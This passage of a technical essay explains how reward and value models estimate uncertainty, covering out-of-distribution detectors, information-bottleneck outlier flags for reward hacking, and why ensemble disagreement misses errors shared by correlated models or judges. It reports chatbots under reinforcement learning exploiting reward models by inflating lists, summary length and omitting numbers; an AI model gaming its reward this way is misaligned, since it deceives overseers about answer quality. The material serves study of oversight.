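1. Run the training options through the network and record each hidden state $z$.
2. Compute the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
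3. For a new option, compute $d(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$.
4. Flag the option if $d$ is above a threshold, usually one that most familiar options stay below.

For a classifier, engineers usually compute one average per class and use the distance to the nearest.

Suppose the features are reported happiness and actual wellbeing, each rated out of 10. In the training options, both average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. An option at (7,7) is 2.8 points from the average in straight-line distance, and an option at (6,4) is 1.4 points away. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.0 and 6.3. The second option has less extreme ratings, but it breaks the pattern in the training options, where people who say they are happy are usually doing well.

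The Bayesian linear head computes its uncertainty with a very similar formula. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* uses, the matrix $H$ doesn't depend on which answer people preferred in each pair, so the uncertainty estimate also measures unfamiliarity.

### Likely doesn't mean familiar

A density model learns how probable different inputs are under the training distribution. An engineer could train one on the judged options and refuse to score any option whose probability is too low.

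Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that density models can fail badly at detecting unfamiliar images. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs and trucks, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which makes the house numbers more likely by a factor of about $2^{3300}$. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothing. Two other types of density model gave the same result.

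By contrast, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not rate the CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely than house numbers. This fits the observation in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) that the problem arises mainly when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data. If the same holds for text, a density model could rate a bland, repetitive answer as very familiar.

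One explanation is that the most probable input need not resemble the usual ones. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about $10^{95}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 900 heads. Yet nearly every real run has about 900 heads, because there are so many such sequences. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would accept 1,000 heads in a row. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues later suggested, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), that the same thing happens with images. They proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is in the normal range for familiar data, and the test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases.

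A better density model doesn't necessarily make a better detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with familiar values drawn from a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar values from one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar values, values farther from 0 are more suspicious, and the AUC for telling the two groups apart is 0.86. Under a badly wrong model, in which higher values are always more suspicious, the AUC is 0.92. If the unfamiliar values were around −2 instead, the wrong model's AUC would fall to 0.08. The best detector therefore depends on what the unfamiliar data look like, which the training data don't show.

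### Prediction error

A third method trains a small network only on familiar inputs and treats its errors as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) describe several versions in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In one, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. The student has not been trained on unfamiliar inputs, so its error on them should be higher. Engineers can flag inputs with high error or penalize their scores when a system chooses between options.

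In the example with three features (reported happiness, actual wellbeing and freedom), suppose the teacher computes a weighted sum with arbitrary weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3). A linear student starts from zero weights and trains on the two options (1,1,0) and (0,0,1). It ends with weights (0.15, 0.15, 0.3), which give both options the same values as the teacher does.

| Option | Teacher | Student | Error |
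|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0), in training | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| (0,0,1), in training | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| (1,1,1), new | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1,0,1), new | 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The student's error is high only for the option whose value the training data don't determine, which the KWIK learner also flagged. But if the teacher's weights on reported happiness and wellbeing had been equal, the student would have matched the teacher on (1,0,1) as well. Such a coincidence is less likely when the teacher has many outputs.

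Autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, use the same idea, with a high reconstruction error as the sign of an unfamiliar input. Salehi and colleagues report that this error can also be high on familiar inputs and low on unfamiliar ones. Shifting a familiar image by a single pixel can make the error high.

### When detection is impossible

Each of these detectors fails on some kinds of input, so theorists have asked whether any detector could work in general. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that trains only on familiar inputs and then receives a mixture in which an unknown share comes from a different distribution. The paper defines detection as learnable if, with enough training data, the learner's error approaches the lowest error that its class of functions allows.

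Fang and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the data, no method is guaranteed to learn the best possible detector from familiar inputs alone, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose 1% of familiar inputs and half of unfamiliar ones fall in the same region. Flagging that region reduces errors overall only if more than about 2% of all inputs are unfamiliar. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so we can't use them to estimate that percentage.

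Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is not learnable for a class of functions that has a finite VC dimension, can flag any single input and can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar results for ranking inputs by unfamiliarity, where the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs doesn't matter.

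For fully connected networks, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of limited length meet this condition, but that helps little in practice. A learner could satisfy the definition by memorising the familiar texts and flagging all others, and in the worst case it would need about as many examples as there are possible texts.

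Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough, even for an unrestricted class of functions. But if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from all the familiar ones, a detector can simply flag any input more than $\tau$ away from every training example. This rule never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training data accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because benchmark data have similarly convenient properties.

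Similar plans may not get similar value judgments. Adding a few words to a plan can completely change people's opinion of it while hardly changing its distance from familiar plans.

### Features that training didn't require

A network mostly learns features that help with its training task, and these may not identify a new kind of input. To show this, Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The classifier had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

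They also estimated how well any detector based on a network's features could do by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, which a real detector wouldn't have. It still couldn't fully separate the two groups on difficult test sets. The error fell only slowly as networks grew, and it was still above 5% for the largest, which had been pretrained on an internet-scale set of images.

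Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated the familiar images from a particular unfamiliar set, the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so an engineer would have to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

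A classifier with a "none of these" output has the same weakness. In one experiment, a network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Strange wording and new considerations

Li, Lu and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, which changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, from semantic shift, which introduces classes for which the model has no label. Replacing handwritten letters with typed ones is a covariate shift. For value judgments, the corresponding distinction is between an option's surface, meaning its wording and format, and the considerations that determine how people would judge it. Each can be familiar or new, which gives four cases.

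Suppose a town trains a value model on residents' ratings of proposals for its parks.

| | Considerations covered by the ratings | A new consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar surface | "Ten new benches and a resurfaced path in Mill Park, £40,000" | "Ten new benches that record nearby conversations and a resurfaced path in Mill Park, £40,000" |
| Unfamiliar surface | The ordinary plan for benches and a path, written as a limerick | A 40-page draft law that makes the river a legal person, with a guardian who can sue polluters |

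The ordinary proposal should get a sound score and no flag. A detector would probably flag both the limerick and the draft law. The limerick's score may still be right, because residents' reasons for liking benches haven't changed, but the draft law's score is a guess.

The recording benches are the dangerous case. No earlier proposal threatened privacy, so privacy never affected a rating and the score is a guess. Yet the proposal looks like hundreds of familiar ones. The January flat from the earlier example has the same problem.

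Mahalanobis distance catches an option with an unusual surface form more easily than one with a single unusual feature. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and familiar options follow a normal distribution. Their squared distances then average 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91, and a threshold that flags 1% of them is about 4,310. If the limerick shifts 1,000 directions by one standard deviation each, it adds 1,000 to the squared distance, and the detector flags it almost every time. If the recording benches shift a single "surveillance" direction by five standard deviations, they add only 25, which raises their chance of being flagged from 1% to about 2%. A detector that looked only at that direction would catch them easily, but its designer would have to know beforehand that surveillance mattered.

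Treating every unfamiliar appearance as a reason for doubt can also make a model less accurate. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier to be uncertain on a set of outlier images. It became better at detecting most kinds of new classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes with an altered appearance fell by more than 10%.

Failing to flag an unfamiliar input can also be harmless. Li, Lu and colleagues took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested whether its uncertainty could detect sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs. They count these acceptances as errors, but SNLI has the same task and the same three answers, so the model's confidence may well have been justified.

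### Outliers among reward-model answers

The evidence on reward models comes mainly from cases with an unusual surface. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained reward models with an information bottleneck, which compresses each answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it. For each number, the network outputs a mean $m$ and a variance $s^2$, and training adds a cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\big),$$

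multiplied by a constant that sets the strength of the compression. The cost is zero when $m = 0$ and $s^2 = 1$ for every answer, in which case the number carries no information. The network therefore has an incentive to keep only information that improves its predictions of human preferences enough to justify the cost.

Miao and colleagues found many outliers in the compressed space when reinforcement learning had gone so far that the reward model's scores kept rising while real quality fell. They did not find this pattern in reward models without the bottleneck.

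*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, tested the pattern on four language models and 15 datasets. It measures each answer's Mahalanobis distance from the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. If the earlier answers follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large. In the example with reported happiness and wellbeing, that probability is 13% for (7,7) and about two in a billion for (6,4). The method flags answers with a probability below 1% and uses the share of flagged answers to track how severe the problem is. Answers that exploited the reward model's flaws were consistently far from the earlier ones, while normal answers stayed close.

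These results are encouraging, but GPT-4 decided which answers counted as exploiting flaws, so the experiments don't show whether the method catches failures that GPT-4 would overlook. Typical examples in this research are very repetitive or overcautious answers, which a detector can recognize from surface features. Similarly, the detector in *From Curiosity to Caution* caught a wrong answer that probably stood out for its formatting. The follow-up also uses the model's own earlier answers as its reference point, and some of those may be unlike anything people have judged.

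The compression could make the dangerous case harder to catch. If no park proposal in the training data raised privacy, keeping information about it would increase the compression penalty without improving predictions on that data. The bottleneck might then remove the one feature that makes the recording benches unusual. It could also keep a misleading feature, such as length, if that feature predicted the training judgments well enough.

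### What the alarms are worth

Salehi and colleagues list the choice of threshold as a basic difficulty in this kind of detection. A detector that catches most bad verdicts can still raise mostly false alarms, because good verdicts usually outnumber bad ones. Suppose a value model scores 1,000 options and gets 50 of them badly wrong. A detector that catches 90% of the bad verdicts and wrongly flags 20% of the good ones would raise 45 correct alarms and 190 false ones.

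- It flags 45 of the 50 bad verdicts and misses 5.
- It also flags 190 of the 950 good verdicts.
- Of its 235 flags, 45 are right, or 19%.
- Among the 765 options without a flag, 5 have bad verdicts, or 0.7%.

The detector is useful even though four out of five of its flags are false. Checking the 235 flagged options finds 45 bad verdicts, whereas checking 235 options at random would find about 12.

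The 90% figure is the share of bad verdicts caught, but tests of detectors usually measure the share of unfamiliar inputs caught. Suppose the detector catches 90% of options with an unfamiliar surface, but only 30 of the 50 bad verdicts concern such options. The other 20 look ordinary, so the detector flags them at the same 20% rate as good verdicts. It then catches 27 of the 30 and 4 of the 20, for a total of 31 bad verdicts caught and 19 missed.

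The calculation also assumes that most options are familiar. If a town starts considering a kind of policy that nobody there has judged before, every option may be new, and many more of the verdicts may be wrong, say 400 of the 1,000.

| 1,000 options | Bad verdicts | Flags | Bad verdicts flagged | Bad verdicts missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly familiar | 50 | 235 | 45 | 5 | 19% |
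| All new, with a strange surface | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 40% |
| All new, with an ordinary surface | 400 | 200 | 80 | 320 | 40% |

When every option looks unfamiliar on the surface, the detector flags them all, so the flags don't help people judge them. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of flags, but the remaining ones would help only if the value model made its worst errors on the most unfamiliar options.

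When every option looks ordinary, the detector flags 20% of them, whether the verdict is good or bad. Of the flagged verdicts, 40% are bad, twice the share for familiar options, so a reviewer who checked only those might conclude that the detector had improved. But 40% of the verdicts on the 800 unflagged options are also bad.

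## What if every model in the ensemble makes the same mistake?

An out-of-distribution test can miss an option that looks ordinary but raises a new consideration, like the park benches that record conversations. Ensemble disagreement could still catch it if some members scored it very differently from others. Often they don't, because whatever caused one member's wrong score affected the others too. An error that all members make in the same direction is called a shared error, and ensemble disagreement doesn't detect it.

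### Five members, one guess

The earlier example with three features (reported happiness, actual wellbeing and freedom) shows how every model can make the same mistake without bad luck. Its two training options, each worth 1, don't determine the value of (1,0,1), where people say they are happy but are not doing well. Suppose an engineer trains five linear value models on those two options by gradient descent, each from different small random starting weights.

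Training settles $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ and $w_3 = 1$ but, as before, leaves the difference $w_1 - w_2$ where it started. The final score of (1,0,1) is therefore

$$w_1 + w_3 = 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2).$$

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value of $w_1 - w_2$ | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| Final score of (1,0,1) | 1.55 | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.44 | 1.53 |

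The scores average 1.50 with a standard deviation of 0.045. If people would judge the option to be worth 1, the mean is off by 0.5, or eleven standard deviations. The members agree only because the engineer chose small starting weights, and weights that give this option a score of 0 or 2 fit the data just as well. Training each member on a different random sample of the judgments wouldn't help much. With a hundred judgments of each judged option, practically every sample contains both of them and still doesn't determine this option's score.

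Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, removes even this small spread. Fitting the data moves $w_1 + w_2$ and $w_3$ back towards their proper values but does not affect the difference $w_1 - w_2$, which keeps shrinking. If the step size and decay strength are both 0.01, the difference is multiplied by 0.9999 at each step. After 50,000 steps, less than 1% of it is left, the standard deviation is 0.0003, and all five members give (1,0,1) a score of about 1.49.

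A Bayesian linear head, by contrast, stays uncertain about (1,0,1) when trained on nearly the same data. *RewardUQ* pulls each of its small heads towards that head's own starting weights. This avoids the collapse but only preserves the spread of the starting weights.

Most reward-model ensembles have less variety than this, since their members start from one pretrained language model. Where the preference data don't settle a question, each member may keep the pretrained model's tendency. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports this idea. It found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open models, have different value biases, and that the same differences appear in the probabilities the original language models assign to words. The biases persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and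 quantity of data.

### Twenty-five models with the same test score

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the shared starting point matters. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch in three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. At each size they ran pretraining five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them.

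The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data of the kind they had trained on. The largest ones chose the better of two Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. But the models often disagreed about new summaries. When each picked the best of 16 candidates, two models with different pretraining seeds made the same choice 40% of the time, and two with the same pretraining seed did so 57% of the time.

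Models also scored their own choices higher than other models did. When a model picked the best of 64 candidate summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average one. Models that shared its pretraining scored the same choice 1.96 points above average, and models with a different pretraining seed scored it 1.68 points above. Even 1.68 may be too high, because all of these models learned from the same human comparisons.

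Eisenstein and colleagues then used ensembles of five reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries. The win rate is the share of posts for which the chosen summary beat one written without selection. A larger reward model, with 79.5% accuracy on human comparisons, decided the winner.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate with the mean score | Win rate with the mean minus one standard deviation |
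|---|---|---|
| A single reward model | 85.3% | |
| Five models differing in fine-tuning seed | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Five models differing in pretraining seed | 90.0% | 89.5% |

Different pretraining seeds helped about twice as much as different fine-tuning seeds. The last column tests disagreement as a warning more directly, by subtracting the members' standard deviation from their mean to steer the choice away from doubtful summaries. This was no better than the plain mean, except for a slight gain with the smaller summary models. The gain in the table comes from averaging, and the members' spread didn't expose the errors that remained.

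The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that hadn't been trained on that data, as the judge. Ensembles still beat single models. Ensembles built from different pretraining seeds still gave the best results on summaries, but on the assistant task the kinds of ensemble didn't differ significantly under best-of-32 selection.

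The ensembles also delayed the damage when reinforcement learning pushed scores higher than selection does. The training includes a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. When Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the strength of that penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 on the assistant task with the smallest reward models, quality, as scored by the larger reward model, fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds.

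### Lists, long summaries and missing numbers

Better scores from an automatic judge don't guarantee that the answers are good, so Eisenstein and colleagues also read the outputs. They found five patterns in them that reinforcement learning had created and the ensembles had not prevented.

- On the assistant task, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50% when the chatbot trained against the ensemble, and likewise for three of its five members. In the human preference data it was about 8%.
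- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the post doubled too.
- Summaries of news articles became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which makes them harder to catch in a factual error.

The lists resemble the three-feature example. About 8% of the preferred answers and about 8% of the rejected ones were lists, so the comparisons gave little indication of how much people value the format. Several members still learned to reward it. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, and that reinforcement learning moves the chatbot's answers into regions where all members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

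The evidence on these habits is limited to an ensemble that used the plain mean, and two of its five members didn't push lists to the same level. A rule that heavily penalised disagreement might have restrained the lists, but it would have had less effect on summary length, which grew substantially under every member.

### What disagreement can measure

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint from August, work out the algebra behind such results. Let $q$ be the true quality of an answer, and let ensemble member $j$ give it the score $r_j = q + e_j$. (Their version also includes a constant offset for each prompt, which doesn't affect the choice among answers to that prompt.) Suppose that the errors $e_j$ average zero across answers, that each has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. For $J$ members,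 the error of the mean score has the variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{J^2}\big(J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2\big) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big).$$

Disagreement, which they define as the average squared distance between the members' scores and the mean score, has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

The true quality $q$ cancels out of $D$, and so does any error common to all members. The two quantities always add up to $\sigma^2$, so with a fixed amount of error per member, whatever doesn't show up as disagreement remains in the mean. For five members with an error variance of 1:

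| Correlation between members' errors | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The ensemble whose members disagree most has the most accurate mean. When the members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, their close agreement makes the estimate look nearly certain, but the variance of their mean is about four times what it would be if they were independent.

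This distorts a lower confidence bound. A disagreement of 0.16 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.45 between members, by the usual formula that divides by $J-1$, so a bound two standard deviations below the mean subtracts 0.89. But the error of the mean has a standard deviation of 0.92, so the bound is less than one standard deviation of that error below the mean. If the errors are normally distributed, the true quality lies below the bound about 16% of the time, compared with the intended 2%. At a correlation of 0, the same rule is far too cautious.

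Adding members doesn't solve the problem. Going from five members to 50 lowers the error variance at a correlation of 0.8 only from 0.84 to 0.80, and no number of members can lower it below 0.80.

None of this means that disagreement is useless for ranking options. Write each member's error as $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is shared by all members and $u_j$ is independent between them. Then

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

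If the members' individual errors are larger on some kinds of answer than on others, both their disagreement and the error of their mean will be higher on those kinds. Disagreement misses the answers on which only the shared error $c$ is large.

### Two worlds with the same scores

A cleverer statistic than the standard deviation might seem able to find $c$. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can if the scores are the only evidence. Take any function $h$ of the answers that averages zero, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

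$$r_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h) = q + e_j.$$

The scores are the same, and so is everything that anyone can compute from them, but the shared error has changed by $h$.

Suppose five reward models all give two list-formatted answers a score of 3 and two plain-prose answers a score of 1. If the models are right, choosing a list over a prose answer gains two points. But if all four answers are worth 2, and every model overrates lists by 1 and underrates prose by 1, choosing a list gains nothing. The ensemble's disagreement is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

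Detecting a mistake shared by every model requires either evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how shared errors behave. For instance, a researcher might assume that shared errors depend on length and estimate that dependence. The result then relies on that assumption instead of outside evidence.

### The cost of choosing among many answers

Shared errors do more harm when a system generates $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score, because this procedure favours answers with positive errors. Suppose the mean score's error on each answer has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the same variance. The expected value of the largest of the $K$ errors is then at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error, so on average its score overstates its quality by at most this amount, apart from any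 constant offset for the prompt.

A similar argument limits how much quality we lose by selecting the answer with the highest mean score. Let $R$ be that answer and $B$ the answer with the highest true quality. Then $q_R + z_R \ge q_B + z_B$, so $q_B - q_R \le z_R - z_B$. The right-hand side can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors, so the expected loss is at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$.

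The table gives the first bound for the five members with an error variance of 1. This bound is the most by which the winner's score can overstate its quality on average.

| Number of answers | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.05 | 2.16 |
| 64 | 1.29 | 2.64 |
| 1,024 | 1.67 | 3.41 |

The bound rises slowly with the number of answers. At a correlation of 0.8, it is about twice as high as for independent members, although the correlated members disagree much less. It holds as long as the errors on the searched answers follow the assumed distribution. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that adapt as they go, but only if the errors stay within the same limits given everything earlier in the search. A chatbot that learns to produce new kinds of answer can violate this condition, and Afrin and Shihab don't claim the bound covers full training against an ensemble.

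### Measuring the shared error with an imperfect reference

Researchers can't detect a shared error from the members' scores alone, so they often compare the ensemble with a stronger model that stands in for the truth. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in this reference looks exactly like a shared error. If the reference score is $q + \eta$, where $q$ is the true value and $\eta$ is independent noise with variance $\tau^2$, subtracting it from the members' scores adds $-\eta$ to every member's apparent error. This raises the estimated error variance of the ensemble mean by $\tau^2$ but doesn't change the disagreement between members.

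A second reference with independent noise can remove this distortion. If we compute the errors relative to each reference separately and take the covariance between the two sets, the noise averages out. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625 and reference noise of variance 1, the estimate was 1.626 with one reference and 0.623 with two.

The correction depends on the reference model's errors being independent of the ensemble's, and it can fail in either direction. If the reference model has learned the same bias as the ensemble, the shared error looks smaller than it is. When the reference error equals the shared error $c$, subtracting the reference leaves only each member's own error $u_j$, and the ensemble appears to have no shared error. This is a concern with the larger reward model in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, because it was trained on the same comparisons as the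 ensembles.

Afrin and Shihab tested their results on simulated and real scores. In simulations with 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of answers, no average exceeded its bound. The bound on lost quality was very loose, since the actual loss was always less than 12% of it.

A test on real models used five reward models and a small language model that wrote up to 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the known solution. On 120 test problems, the plain mean of all five reward models picked a correct answer 10% of the time, while perfect selection would have succeeded about 37% of the time. Using five models instead of one improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average and overstated the quality of the chosen answer less. Penalising disagreement improved on the plain mean by 0.8 points, with a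 confidence interval from −1.7 to 4.2. The other rules tested, including taking the lowest member's score and weighting members by their error covariance, were no easier to distinguish from the mean.

This test has a true answer to compare with, but it covers one task and one weak answer generator that gets only 3% of its attempts right. The open-ended prompts had no such check. Two reference reward models from different families ranked the answers to those prompts with a correlation of −0.21, so at least one of the models was a poor guide to quality. Afrin and Shihab confirmed their two-reference correction only in simulation. They also derived a guarantee for real scores that doesn't assume normal tails, but with 80 pairs of answers its bounds were too wide to exclude anything. They estimate that the guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs to be useful.

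They also tried using disagreement to choose training prompts. In three paired training runs, a chatbot trained on prompts with high disagreement scored 0.023 higher on average than one trained on random prompts, with a confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three runs are too few to show whether this helps, although the result is consistent with Gleave and Irving's study, in which disagreement did not beat random choice.

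### Models from different companies

Building the ensemble from models with different makers, architectures and data does not make their errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

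Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after accounting for company and architecture. Some of this similarity is probably because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. For an ensemble, it hardly matters whether tempting options or shared data caused the similarity, since disagreement between members can't reveal a mistake they all make.

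*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and the more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

Goel and colleagues also found that language models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's free-text answers correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%. The effect remained after controlling for accuracy, though the researchers note that they showed a correlation, not a cause, and that their questions were all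 multiple-choice.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the lost independence. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and the formula for the effective number of independent votes is

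$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.2,$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation. It is the same quantity as $1/\text{Var}(\bar e)$ in the algebra above, with an error variance of 1. However many similar models one adds, it can't exceed $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. On RewardBench, the benchmark of answer pairs, the nine judges amounted to 2.0 independent votes. Afrin and Shihab measured an effective size of about 1.5 for four reward models from three families, relative to a reference model from a fourth.

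Kohli's figures also show how well disagreement flags errors. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and 290 of those labels were right. The majority vote was right on 720 items overall, so unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time and split verdicts 63% of the time. A reviewer who checked all 681 split verdicts would catch 251 of the panel's 280 errors and miss the 29 that were unanimous. Kohli calculates that unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time if the judges had been independent.

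Some of these errors may be cases where people were divided and the models sided with the minority. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much the 100 people disagreed, which accounted for only about 7% of the accuracy the panel lost through correlation, or 14% with finer groups. The sentences were also of a familiar kind, and the data can't show how often models from different families would agree on a wrong verdict about something no one has judged.

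The newest evidence comes from outside English-language benchmarks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on questions about the Colombian legal system, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so at least one model disagreed with the majority in about 90% of the cases where the majority was wrong. Flagging every question on which the models disagreed would have caught most of the majority's mistakes, but it would also have flagged many correct answers.

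Reward models from different makers can also make the same mistakes because many of them learn from the same public datasets of human preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models wrote many of the answers in these datasets, and suggests that reward models trained on them may reward those families' recognisable style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) built pairs of answers that isolate particular superficial features. Preference models went against the majority of human judges in 39.4% of the comparisons. The presence of these features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's, and the paper traces the models' reliance on them to artefacts in the training data. Ensemble members trained on data with the same artefacts would probably agree about these features. Engineers can deliberately train members to differ,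 but they first need to know where the members' agreement is unfounded.

### When the judgments are biased

Models in an ensemble can share an error because the data leave a question open or because they all pick up the same pattern by accident. They can also share an error because the people who made the training judgments shared it, in which case even models that learn those judgments perfectly will repeat it.

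Suppose the town's residents rate options by visiting for an afternoon and asking people whether they are happy. They can't see actual wellbeing, so they give the option (1,0,1) a value of 2, though they would have given it 1 after a closer look. The three labels now determine all the weights as (1,0,1), so only reported happiness and freedom count. Every linear member reaches these weights from any starting point, so disagreement is zero on every possible option. The KWIK learner would not output "I don't know", and a Bayesian head with enough such judgments would have low uncertainty.

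More data makes ensemble disagreement a weaker warning of a shared error. If people overrate flattering answers by 0.5 points, and each member learns from its own sample of $n$ judgments with random noise of standard deviation 1, the members' estimates spread by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the 0.5-point error remains. The spread is 0.1 with 100 judgments and 0.01 with 10,000, so the error is five times the spread in the first case and fifty times in the second.

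In the data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, people preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying from the original post. This preference may be partly justified, since a longer summary can contain more of what matters. Reinforcement learning amplified this slight preference until the summaries were twice as long, and the ensemble didn't prevent this because all its members had learned the same preference.

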